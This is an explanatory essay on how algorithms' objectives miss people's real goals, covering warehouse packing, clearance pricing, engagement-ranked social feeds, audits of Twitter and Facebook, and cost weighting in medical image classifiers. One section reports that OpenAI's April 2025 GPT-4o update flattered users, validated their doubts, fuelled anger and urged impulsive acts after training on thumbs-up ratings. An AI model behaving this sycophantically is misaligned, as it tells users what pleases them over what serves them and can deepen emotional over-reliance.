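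### Boxes that workers would not use

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, used an algorithm to tell warehouse workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. The algorithm's objective was to fill boxes as fully as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. They usually switched to a larger box, which took more time and used more material.

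Sun and colleagues distinguish between *information deviations*, in which the worker knows something that leads to a better solution, and *complexity deviations*, in which the worker cannot or does not want to follow the instructions exactly. For example, a worker who sees that a jacket can be folded flat may find a better way to pack it, while one who has to fit twelve awkward items into a tight space may give up and fetch a larger box.

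The researchers trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They tested the new algorithm by randomly assigning orders to it or to the original. The study covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to a summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues. Among the packages the model identified, the rate of switching to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

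The original objective left out the effort of packing a tight box. The new algorithm accounts for some of that effort, whether or not the worker's reason is good. However, some workers who would have managed with the smaller box now receive a larger one, so Alibaba would have to weigh the extra cardboard against the time saved.

### When a pattern is only a habit

Both the supermarket and the warehouse researchers could predict overrides from the facts of each case, and both used the predictions to improve the system. This suggests that researchers can look for conditions under which people consistently depart from the advice, identify a cost that would explain the pattern, and add it to the rule. They can then test whether the new rule improves something the organisation values. If it does, the pattern was probably worth learning from.

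The final test is essential because bad habits also follow patterns. UCLA Anderson Review reports that managers at the clothing chain Zara often ignored a system that recommended prices for clearance sales, in some cases more than half the time. Before they had the system, they cut prices according to how quickly stock was falling, aiming to have none left at the end of the sale. Stock was easier to see than revenue, which the system was meant to increase. A rule that learned from these managers, as the supermarket rule did, could have copied their habit of clearing stock at the expense of revenue.

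Zara later gave managers feedback on their revenue and made it easier to interpret. According to IESE, the business school, *Believing in Analytics* by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that this feedback made managers follow the system more, especially those who had overridden it most. The change is hard to explain if managers had a settled preference for empty shelves. But managers may also have learned from the feedback what head office would judge them on, which would have changed their incentives as well as their understanding.

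People can also depart from an algorithm's advice systematically, for reasons unrelated to their goals. In three experiments on predicting demand, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, giving each the same weight every time. If the algorithm predicts 100 sales and a manager expects 140, the manager might order 120 whether or not they know about a festival next door. The *Management Science* overview reports that telling people which facts the algorithm had used helped them judge when their own information was worth adding.

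Managers may also override a model to serve someone else's goal. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, reports that managers improved on a model's forecasts when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but made the forecasts worse when stakeholders pressured them. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* suggests limiting stakeholders' influence or changing contracts to align their interests with the company's, for example by selling goods on consignment. Even if the pressure produces a stable pattern of overrides, the retailer would not want to build that pattern into the objective.

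The inspection pilot leaves more possibilities open. The overrides did not clearly reduce any of the several burdens proposed to explain them. This makes those explanations less likely, but inspectors could still have been making mistakes, pursuing an unmeasured goal or planning their routes in a way that the distance test missed. With only 361 inspections, the pilot could also have missed small improvements.

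### Stating goals that are hard to measure

A company can identify what its algorithm lacks before anyone has to override it. *Algorithms Need Managers, Too*, by Luca, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, advises managers on how to use predictive algorithms. According to Melnick's *How to manage your algorithms* (2016), one of its main recommendations is to state every goal, including "soft" ones that are hard to measure. People often leave such goals unsaid because they expect colleagues to understand them, which works with people but not with algorithms. The second recommendation, according to RSM's *How to manage algorithms* (2021), is to minimise myopia, meaning too narrow a focus on short-term results.

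This advice would have helped in Boston, where the department knew that distance mattered but sent out lists in random order. Grouping the restaurants by location would have removed the inspectors' main objection and made any remaining overrides easier to interpret. But the advice works only for goals that managers can name in advance. For example, a supermarket executive who has never unpacked a delivery may not think to mention the Saturday workload.

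Sometimes people recognise a goal only when they see a plan that neglects it. The *Management Science* overview describes how Lian and colleagues helped San Francisco's school district choose new start times. Their system let officials explore thousands of timetables that were all close to the best on the stated criteria, and so discover objectives they had not specified at first. The district adopted a new schedule that saved $5 million a year, and the people it affected were more satisfied.

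## Social media feeds: clicks and what users say they want

Social media companies infer what users want to see from what they click on. They seldom ask users what they dislike about their feeds, whereas San Francisco's school officials could look at a timetable and say what they disliked about it. The user is the decision maker and the label is the user's own behaviour, so the label misses their goals whenever users do things they don't really want to do.

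### How a feed ranks posts

Users of Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company's software removes illegal posts, selects candidates for each user and ranks them. Keeping users entertained is too vague a goal for choosing between two posts, so platforms predict whether users will take particular actions, collectively called engagement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten such actions, including replying and lingering on a post for two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

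The platform gives each action $a$ a weight $w_a$, multiplies it by the predicted chance $\hat{p}_a$ that the user will take that action, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,\hat{p}_a$$

Twitter's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. An invented example, in which a like always counts as 1, shows how much the choice of weights can matter.

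| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 | Score if a reply counts as 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| An article about gardening | 10% | 0.5% | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 3% | 4% | 0.07 | 1.11 |

Both columns use the same predictions, but the insult moves from last place to first. It overtakes the photo once a reply counts for more than about 5.7 likes. The weight given to replies is a value judgement, like the threshold for jailing a defendant. The user may also be replying to the insult to argue with it.

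### A user with two selves

Platforms earn more from advertising when users stay longer, which may give them a reason to show people feeds they regret reading. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, set that motive aside and imagine a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. The platform is like a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

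In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability $p$. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. While the reflective self is still interested, it gains an average value $v$ from each post, and it stays interested after each post with probability $q$. Each post also means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

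On average, the reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ posts and gains $v-W$ from each. After that, the user remains only as long as the impulsive self keeps scrolling, which adds an average of $p/(1-p)$ posts at a cost of $W$ each. The expected number of posts viewed, $T$, and the expected net benefit, $S$, are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

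The reflective self can foresee this, so the user never opens the app if $S$ would be negative. Suppose $v$ is 2, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content harder to stop scrolling through.

| Chance that the impulsive self takes over ($p$) | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user stays away | A visit would have given −4 |

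The platform has data only on the number of posts viewed. In that data, visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits, so the longest visits come when the benefit to the user has fallen to zero.

But longer visits can also leave the user better off. If the platform keeps $p$ at 0 and raises $q$ from 0.8 to 0.89 by finding content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, the user again views about nine posts, and the benefit rises to about 9. An experiment that measured only the length of visits could not distinguish this change from the one that left the user with a benefit of 1.

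Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users if no content strongly tempts their impulsive selves and all of it is about equally valuable. The second condition matters because a long series of instructional videos can keep someone watching for longer than one short video that answers their question. Strongly tempting content is not always harmful, because if the most gripping posts are also more enjoyable on reflection, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point before they diverge.

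A platform can look for signs that impulse is keeping users on the app. Opening the app is a more reflective decision than staying on it, so longer visits by fewer people are a warning. If many users leave as soon as they are reminded to take a break, that also suggests they had stayed only out of impulse. Minimising the time that users regret would be a poor goal, however, because regret is lowest when nobody visits.

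The model assumes that only the reflective self's wishes count. It also leaves out habit, so it cannot describe a feed that changes what its users enjoy.

### Inferring the wish behind the click

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, extend the point to any algorithm that learns from human behaviour. They argue that developers often predict an action when they want to know the mental state behind it, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion. They compare inferring that mental state to using sonar. A submarine's crew can measure only how long a sound takes to return, and they need the physics of sound in water to convert that time into a distance. To infer a preference from a click, a developer similarly needs a theory of why people click.

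More data would not help, as with any label that doesn't capture the goal. The usual methods for balancing several objectives would not help either, because they need a measure of each objective, such as journey time and fuel use in a route planner, and a feed has no measure of what its user would want on reflection.

The same gap affects algorithms that imitate experts, such as the judges discussed earlier. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, according to research that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite. An algorithm trained on their diagnoses would therefore need to account for how long they had been working, which developers typically don't record.

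Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put the hidden assumption into symbols. For a person in circumstances $X$, let $D(X)$ be the actual choice and $D^*(X)$ the choice that the person would make after thinking carefully about all the available information. The error is

$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X)$$

Ordinary recommender systems rely on the assumption that this error averages out to zero among similar people in similar situations. If almost everyone scrolls for too long, the errors are systematic and the assumption fails.

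Developers have corrected at least one such error. People tend to click on the first search results partly because they come first. Researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eyes, and search engines could then allow for it in their rankings. Most psychological findings are too vague to use this way. An engineer can't work out how far to move a post up the feed from the finding that hurried people rely more on stereotypes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept that general methods for inferring mental states do not yet exist, so they diagnose the problem and propose a programme of research.

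### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects users' own choices of whom to follow, so comparing the two isolates what the ranking adds. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

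Milli and colleagues reported the differences below in standard deviations of the chronological feed, in the version of their study first released in 2023.

| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
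| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm overall, and those tweets made them feel a little happier. But the political tweets it chose were angrier, and users wanted them less than those in a chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend longer on the site with the engagement-based feed, so a company looking only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred it.

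The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person had said they wanted to see. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's feed, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the range of views in this way, but it added a goal that the users had not stated.

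Twenty tweets is a small pool, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them. Perhaps people would welcome polite tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The study measured how people felt right after reading a tweet, and those feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

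Epstein and colleagues compared the personal values of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 with the values expressed in their feeds. The users followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated slightly negatively with their own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues looked for the source of the mismatch in the different kinds of engagement.

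Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and among Democrats the relationship was slightly negative. If people often reply to disagree, an algorithm that weights replies heavily will show them more of what they object to, which they will also reply to. This explanation fits the worked ranking above, but it is based on 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether it is causal.

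Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that such loops are to be expected. Quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. An algorithm rewarded for accurate prediction will therefore specialise in these reactions, and the posts it selects will provoke more of them. This resembles the case of the data scientists who dropped outcomes that were hard to predict, except that here the selection happens through training, without anyone deciding on it. Lerman offers no new data, and the paper's wider claims about polarisation and teenagers' mental health go well beyond what the Twitter audits can support.

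### Whether quick choices are more biased

If feeds learn from impulse, an algorithm trained on hurried choices should be more biased than one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this by asking people to choose four films from a list of recommendations, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and sex. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, while the others had fifteen minutes and a clock that counted only minutes. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones.

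| Participants and conditions | Extra chance of choosing a film recommended by someone from their own group | Places by which the algorithm favoured those films |
|---|---|---|
| 981 people, unhurried | 1.4 points | About 1 |
| 981 people, rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 |
| 753 white men, unhurried | 0.8 points (could be chance) | 1.9 |
| 753 white men, rushed | 0.5 points (could be chance) | 3.3 |

The first experiment fits the theory. In the second, the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased, but people were no more biased when they hurried, so the algorithm's bias is hard to attribute to haste. Agan and colleagues conclude instead that an algorithm averages out much of the noise in individual choices and then ranks films by what remains, so a preference too small to detect in the choices can still move a film several places.

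The researchers also audited two algorithms at Facebook. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly, and People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose with more care. The researchers asked 662 American users how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts that a user wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. For friend suggestions, they found no detectable difference. They also compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users in India. The gap in News Feed was 1.11 places, and they again detected none in friend suggestions, though that estimate was less precise.

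A shift of about one place in sixty is small for any one post, but it may add up because people read from the top and favour their own group again when they respond. In the American data, own-group friends wrote 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed and 59.9% of the ten that users had most recently responded to.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of haste, since the two algorithms differ in other ways and Facebook does not publish how they work. But it suggests that platforms should check which actions their algorithms learn from. TikTok's formula, for example, reportedly combined predicted viewing time with predicted comments, although commenting takes more thought than watching. Agan and colleagues propose surveying a small sample of users to find the kinds of posts for which behaviour and stated preferences differ, then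 correcting the ranking for everyone.

Asking people what they wanted reduced favouritism based on race and religion on Facebook, but on Twitter it filled the feed with posts from the reader's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own side on purpose. If so, a feed that follows users' considered wishes will be partisan.

### Can users say what they want?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, with some reason. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone might say in a survey that they dislike angry political posts because that is the respectable thing to say. Or they might dislike reading about a scandal and still be glad to know about it.

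The Facebook audit is partly protected against this because participants did not know it concerned race. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. The Twitter audit is more vulnerable, since its questions were openly about politics and hostility.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a choice is stable. A platform could show a small random sample of users the same decision framed in different ways and see whether they change their minds. A choice that stays the same across framings is more likely to be a considered one. The researchers call the test imperfect, and a choice based on a firmly held prejudice would pass it.

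Platforms can also reply that they don't rely on clicks alone. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies already use predictions of users' survey answers in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. The two-selves model predicts this effect, because the reflective self decides whether to return. But surveys produce far less data than clicks, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

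### An over-agreeable chatbot

OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, showed the limits of asking users what they want. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later.

For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal (a score that the model is trained to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the changes weakened its primary reward signal. The new signal may not have been the only cause. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that several changes, including some to the model's memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

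According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users in a trial responded well. The trial had the same weakness as the training signal, because both measured whether people liked the answers at the time.

A thumbs-up is more deliberate than lingering on a tweet and much closer to the survey answers that critics of engagement recommend. It still skewed the training, as did the public votes against chatbots that refuse requests. People can sincerely approve of an answer that does them no good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Counting how often people return would be a risky way to measure that, because people also return when they are emotionally over-reliant on a chatbot, one of the dangers OpenAI named.

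### Recommenders with different preferences

A recommender can sometimes help its user more if its preferences differ from the user's. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that picks a shortlist from which a person chooses. The person has a true order of preference but sometimes misjudges it.

In one example, Alice is choosing between three routes, and an algorithm can show her two of them. She likes the first best and the third least, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the best. If the algorithm ranked the routes as she does, it would offer the first and second, and she would choose wrongly 10% of the time. If it ranked the third above the second, it would offer the first and third. Alice never confuses those two, so she would always choose the best one.

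The benefit depends on which option the algorithm leaves out. If it dropped the first route, Alice could never choose well. The problem is harder when one algorithm serves many people, because a fixed shortlist of two cannot contain the favourites of three groups that each prefer a different option. Song and colleagues prove that the algorithm with the highest total benefit never varies its ranking at random, but they also find cases where an algorithm must use some randomness to leave every group better off than it would be without help.

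These results are theoretical, and Alice's mistakes are random, whereas the impulsive self influences choices consistently. Still, the difference in preferences is useful in this example because the algorithm removes the option that the person tends to choose by mistake. A feed trained on engagement tends to do the opposite, because it counts mistaken clicks the same as any others.

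## Building the decision maker's costs into training

In most of the examples so far, the objective function left out a goal or measured it badly. Sometimes, however, people agree on the goal and can quantify it. A missed case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually means an unnecessary test or treatment. A hospital can include this difference in the objective function, so that missed cases count for more during training. Or it can train the algorithm in the usual way and account for the difference afterwards, when it turns predicted risks into decisions.

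Developers often give rarer classes more weight in training. *CheXNet* (2017), a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays, used a loss in which each image with pneumonia counted for far more than an image without it. The weights came from the rarity of pneumonia in the data, not from an estimate of the harm each kind of error would cause.

### Two routes to the same decision

Suppose a missed case does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. By the formula used earlier for a judge's threshold, the hospital should treat a patient whose risk $p$ satisfies

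$$p > \frac{1}{1+10} = \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9.1\%$$

Among 1,000 patients with a 20% risk of pneumonia, treating everyone causes 800 false alarms and 800 units of harm. Sending everyone home misses 200 cases and causes 2,000 units of harm, even though "no pneumonia" is the right diagnosis for most of the patients.

The threshold works only if the predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have pneumonia. The standard loss encourages calibration, so the hospital can apply the 1 in 11 rule without retraining the model.

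The other route puts the costs into the loss:

$$L_w(y,m) = -\left[\,10\,y\log m + (1-y)\log(1-m)\,\right]$$

For a group of patients whose true risk is $q$, this loss is smallest when the algorithm's score is

$$m = \frac{10q}{10q + (1-q)}$$

| True risk | Best score under the neutral loss | Best score under the 10 to 1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 17% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% |
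| 50% | 50% | 91% |

A 50% threshold on the weighted scores therefore selects the same patients as a 9.1% threshold on the neutral ones. The weighted scores are no longer probabilities, but a developer can recover the risk by running the formula backwards:

$$q = \frac{m}{m + 10(1-m)}$$

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) checked this on chest X-rays in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. Weighting inflated the scores by about as much as the theory predicts, and the reverse formula brought them close to the true rates of pneumonia.

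If both algorithms learn equally well, the choice between them makes no difference. Many developers expect the weighted one to learn better because its training gives more weight to the errors that matter most. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the aligned learning premise and finds it false in both applications tested.

### Chest X-rays and photographs

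For the first application, the researchers used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with either one disease or "no finding". They trained a 121-layer neural network modelled on a successor to CheXNet. For the second, they used a vision transformer (a newer kind of network) with 86 million parameters to classify everyday images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

In each test, the researchers picked one class, such as pneumonia, and gave it 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one version of the network on the weighted loss and another on the neutral loss, then adjusted the second version's predictions using the formula above with the 99 to 1 weighting. They ran each version five times and judged both on new images by the weighted loss that the first version had trained on.

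| Class with 99 times the weight | Weighted loss after weighted training | Weighted loss after neutral training and adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
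| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Neutral training with adjustment did better than weighted training every time. For every class except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. Without the adjustment, however, neutral predictions did worse than weighted ones in the pneumonia test.

The differences in actual classifications were smaller. Autor and colleagues also scored each version by how many images it classified correctly, counting those in the emphasised class 99 times. Neutral training improved this score by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for pneumothorax, but made no difference on average for the other two chest conditions and added less than 1% for cats and maple trees. The pneumonia figure is also uncertain because only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. If the proportion was similar in the test images, there were only about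 55 cases to find, and a few of them could change the result.

The choice of approach may make little difference in the 10 to 1 example, which has only two classes, pneumonia or not. In earlier work, three of the four researchers found a statistically significant but economically small effect in a two-class pneumonia task. They suspect that the problem grows with the number of classes.

### How a lopsided loss can weaken learning

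Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two rewards in training, one for learning to tell patients apart and one for choosing how to classify them given what the algorithm has learned. A lopsided loss gives the right reward for choosing, but it can reduce the reward for learning.

An algorithm might not yet be able to distinguish patients with a 30% risk from an equal number with a 70% risk. Under the neutral loss, it would score them all at 50%, and learning the difference would move the scores to 30% and 70%. Under a 99 to 1 loss, the best score for the mixed group is already 99%, and learning the difference would move the scores only to about 98% and 99.6%, a change too small to reduce the loss much.

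Training changes the network in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest. If telling these patients apart hardly reduces the loss, training does little to make the network learn the X-ray features that distinguish them.

The table shows how much the average loss falls when an algorithm learns to separate two equal halves of a group, with the weights scaled to average 1.

| Risks in the two halves | Neutral loss | 10 to 1 loss | 99 to 1 loss |
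|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 0.082 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

Multiplying all the weights by a constant would not solve the problem, because developers would have to make each training step smaller to compensate.

In the bottom row, however, weighting at 10 to 1 increases the reward for separating low-risk patients, who are closest to the 9.1% threshold. That seems desirable, since the hospital should treat patients at both 30% and 70% risk anyway. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting raises the reward at extreme probabilities and might even help where the early stages of learning are very easy. So they must be arguing that the lost rewards elsewhere matter more. This is plausible if a network has to learn what diseased lungs generally look like before it can make fine distinctions among nearly healthy ones, but the experiments don't test it directly.

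Incentives also cannot be the whole explanation. If an algorithm reached the lowest possible weighted loss on new patients, no other algorithm could do better on that measure. Weighted training can do worse than another method only because real training has limited data and proceeds by small steps that may not reach the best solution.

A rival explanation is that the training data were limited. When about 190 pneumonia images in the training set each count 99 times, chance features of those few images strongly influence the network. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical argument, that equal weights use the data more efficiently. They object that neutral training should then have done better even without the adjustment. This objection is weak, because unadjusted neutral predictions don't account for the 99 to 1 costs and would score badly however much the network had learned.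 But rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the percentage gap was largest on CIFAR-10, where cats make up a tenth of the images.

### When weighted training does better

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) already advised training first and applying costs later for the standard methods of the time, arguing that rebalancing the training data had little effect on what those methods learned. Autor and colleagues add evidence that building costs into training can do harm.

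Results for other methods are more mixed. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that estimating first and deciding later is better when there is plenty of data and the family of formulas includes the true pattern. When the family doesn't include it, building the decision into training is better.

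For example, suppose risk rises with age along a curve, but the developer can fit only a straight line, which can't be right at every age. With 10 to 1 costs, accuracy matters most where the risk is near 9%, but neutral training may give up accuracy there to fit patients whose risk is near 60%. Large neural networks can fit very complicated patterns, which may be why neutral training did well on images.

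*Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* draws the same distinction but reaches the opposite conclusion, recommending weighted training after tests on several real datasets. In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues compared strategies on nine datasets and found that applying costs at the decision stage generally mattered more than the loss used in training. So a developer can't assume that either approach is always better, but leaving costs out of the final decision is usually a bigger mistake than leaving them out of training.

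Building the decision into training can also help when places are limited. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) studied classifiers that may select only a fixed number of cases. Tuning the algorithm for that limit worked better than tuning it without the limit and cutting off the list at the limit afterwards. A hospital that has bought a finished algorithm may only be able to cut off the list.

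Decisions that combine several predictions are riskier still. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* constructs cases in which predicting first and deciding later is worse by an unlimited amount. Multiplying separate predictions of a shop's average price and average sales, for example, will overestimate its revenue if sales fall whenever prices rise.

### When costs can be applied afterwards

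To apply costs after training, the decision maker needs the predicted probabilities. If a tool reports only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a colour like the job test's green, yellow and red, its designers have already made part of the decision by setting the cutoffs.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold gives no guarantee about error rates when an algorithm is overconfident. Developers often balance the training data by duplicating rare cases or discarding common ones, which can make the probabilities less accurate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that such corrections didn't help logistic regression rank patients and made it greatly overestimate their risk, which could lead to overtreatment.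 *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found similar damage in algorithms built from many decision trees, although one recalibration step afterwards repaired most of it.

Developers can't always undo weighting that was built into training. If there is one weight per class, they can divide the weights out, as in the formula above. But if the costs are the same for two illnesses, the best scores give only the combined chance of the two. If a drug for just one of them later becomes available, developers can't recover the separate probabilities. Dividing out the weights also doesn't restore anything the network failed to learn.

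Where it is possible, applying costs afterwards lets two hospitals with different priorities share one algorithm. It also allows costs to vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount $x$ of a fraudulent card payment that it approves and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a payment gains the equivalent of $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it wasn't. The bank should refuse when the chance of fraud exceeds

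$$\frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

which is about 23% for a $50 payment and 3% for a $2,000 one.

These methods don't help when a goal is missing altogether. The 99 to 1 ratio, which the researchers chose themselves, weighs one kind of diagnostic error against another. It doesn't account for a patient's fear of hospital or the other uses of a bed. Similarly, no threshold would have turned the health-cost algorithm's predicted bills into a measure of illness. Autor and colleagues also leave out fairness, sequential decisions and changes in the kinds of patients an algorithm is used on.

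### What people want from a forecast

People who use numerical forecasts, such as next week's sales, also have preferences about errors. Developers often train forecasting algorithms to minimise squared error, which counts an error of 10 a hundred times as much as an error of 1. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 studies which suggest that most people weigh errors differently, caring much more about the difference between exactly right and slightly wrong than about the difference between wrong and very wrong.

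A penalty of $e^{\alpha}$, where $e$ is the size of an error, is one way to express such preferences. In squared error, $\alpha$ is 2. When $\alpha$ is below 1, each further unit of error adds less to the penalty than the one before.

In one study, participants saw how many spotted petals 35 flowers had, from none to five, and predicted the number on the next flower. The mean was 3.2, which minimises squared error, and the median was 4, which minimises absolute error. The most common value was 5, and 68% of participants predicted within half a petal of it. In another study, people's weekly lunch purchases clustered at zero and five. About 61% of predictions were close to zero or five, although the mean was 2.4. Participants who were better with numbers were more likely to choose a common value, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

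Dietvorst also asked people to choose between two algorithms. The first was exactly right in six of nine practice rounds but missed the others by 3, 7 and 11. The second minimised squared error and was never exactly right. Participants' pay fell with the square of the error, so they would have earned about $1.01 on average with the first and about $1.07 with the second, but 87% chose the first.

Most people would not accept large errors in exchange for occasional perfect predictions. When one algorithm was always off by 1 and another was perfect in two rounds out of ten but off by 4 or 8 in the rest, 92% chose the first.

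These preferences can affect whether people use an algorithm at all. In a further study, participants could rely on their own forecasts, which were off by 1.77 on average, or on an algorithm's. An algorithm that was always off by 1 was used by 36% of participants, compared with 51% for one that was exactly right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, although both had the same average error and expected pay. Some people who reject an algorithm may therefore be objecting to how its errors are distributed.

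The participants were online workers making low-stakes predictions, and Dietvorst notes that preferences may change when people set a policy or face real consequences. A wish to be right can also conflict with a person's other goals. For a patient with a 20% risk of pneumonia, "no pneumonia" is the forecast most likely to be right, but the hospital should treat the patient if missing a case is 10 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. An algorithm that estimates the probability of each outcome can serve both purposes, because its users can take the most likely outcome as a forecast and still weigh how bad each error would be when they decide.

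Dietvorst's results also make prediction mistakes harder to identify. Researchers often ask people for a forecast, compare the average answer with the average outcome, and treat any gap as evidence of biased beliefs. In a 1978 study, students predicted that they would live ten years longer than average, and the researcher considered this self-serving. But in the United States in 2015, the average age at death was 78.9 and the most common was 87. The students could have been predicting the most common age fairly accurately.
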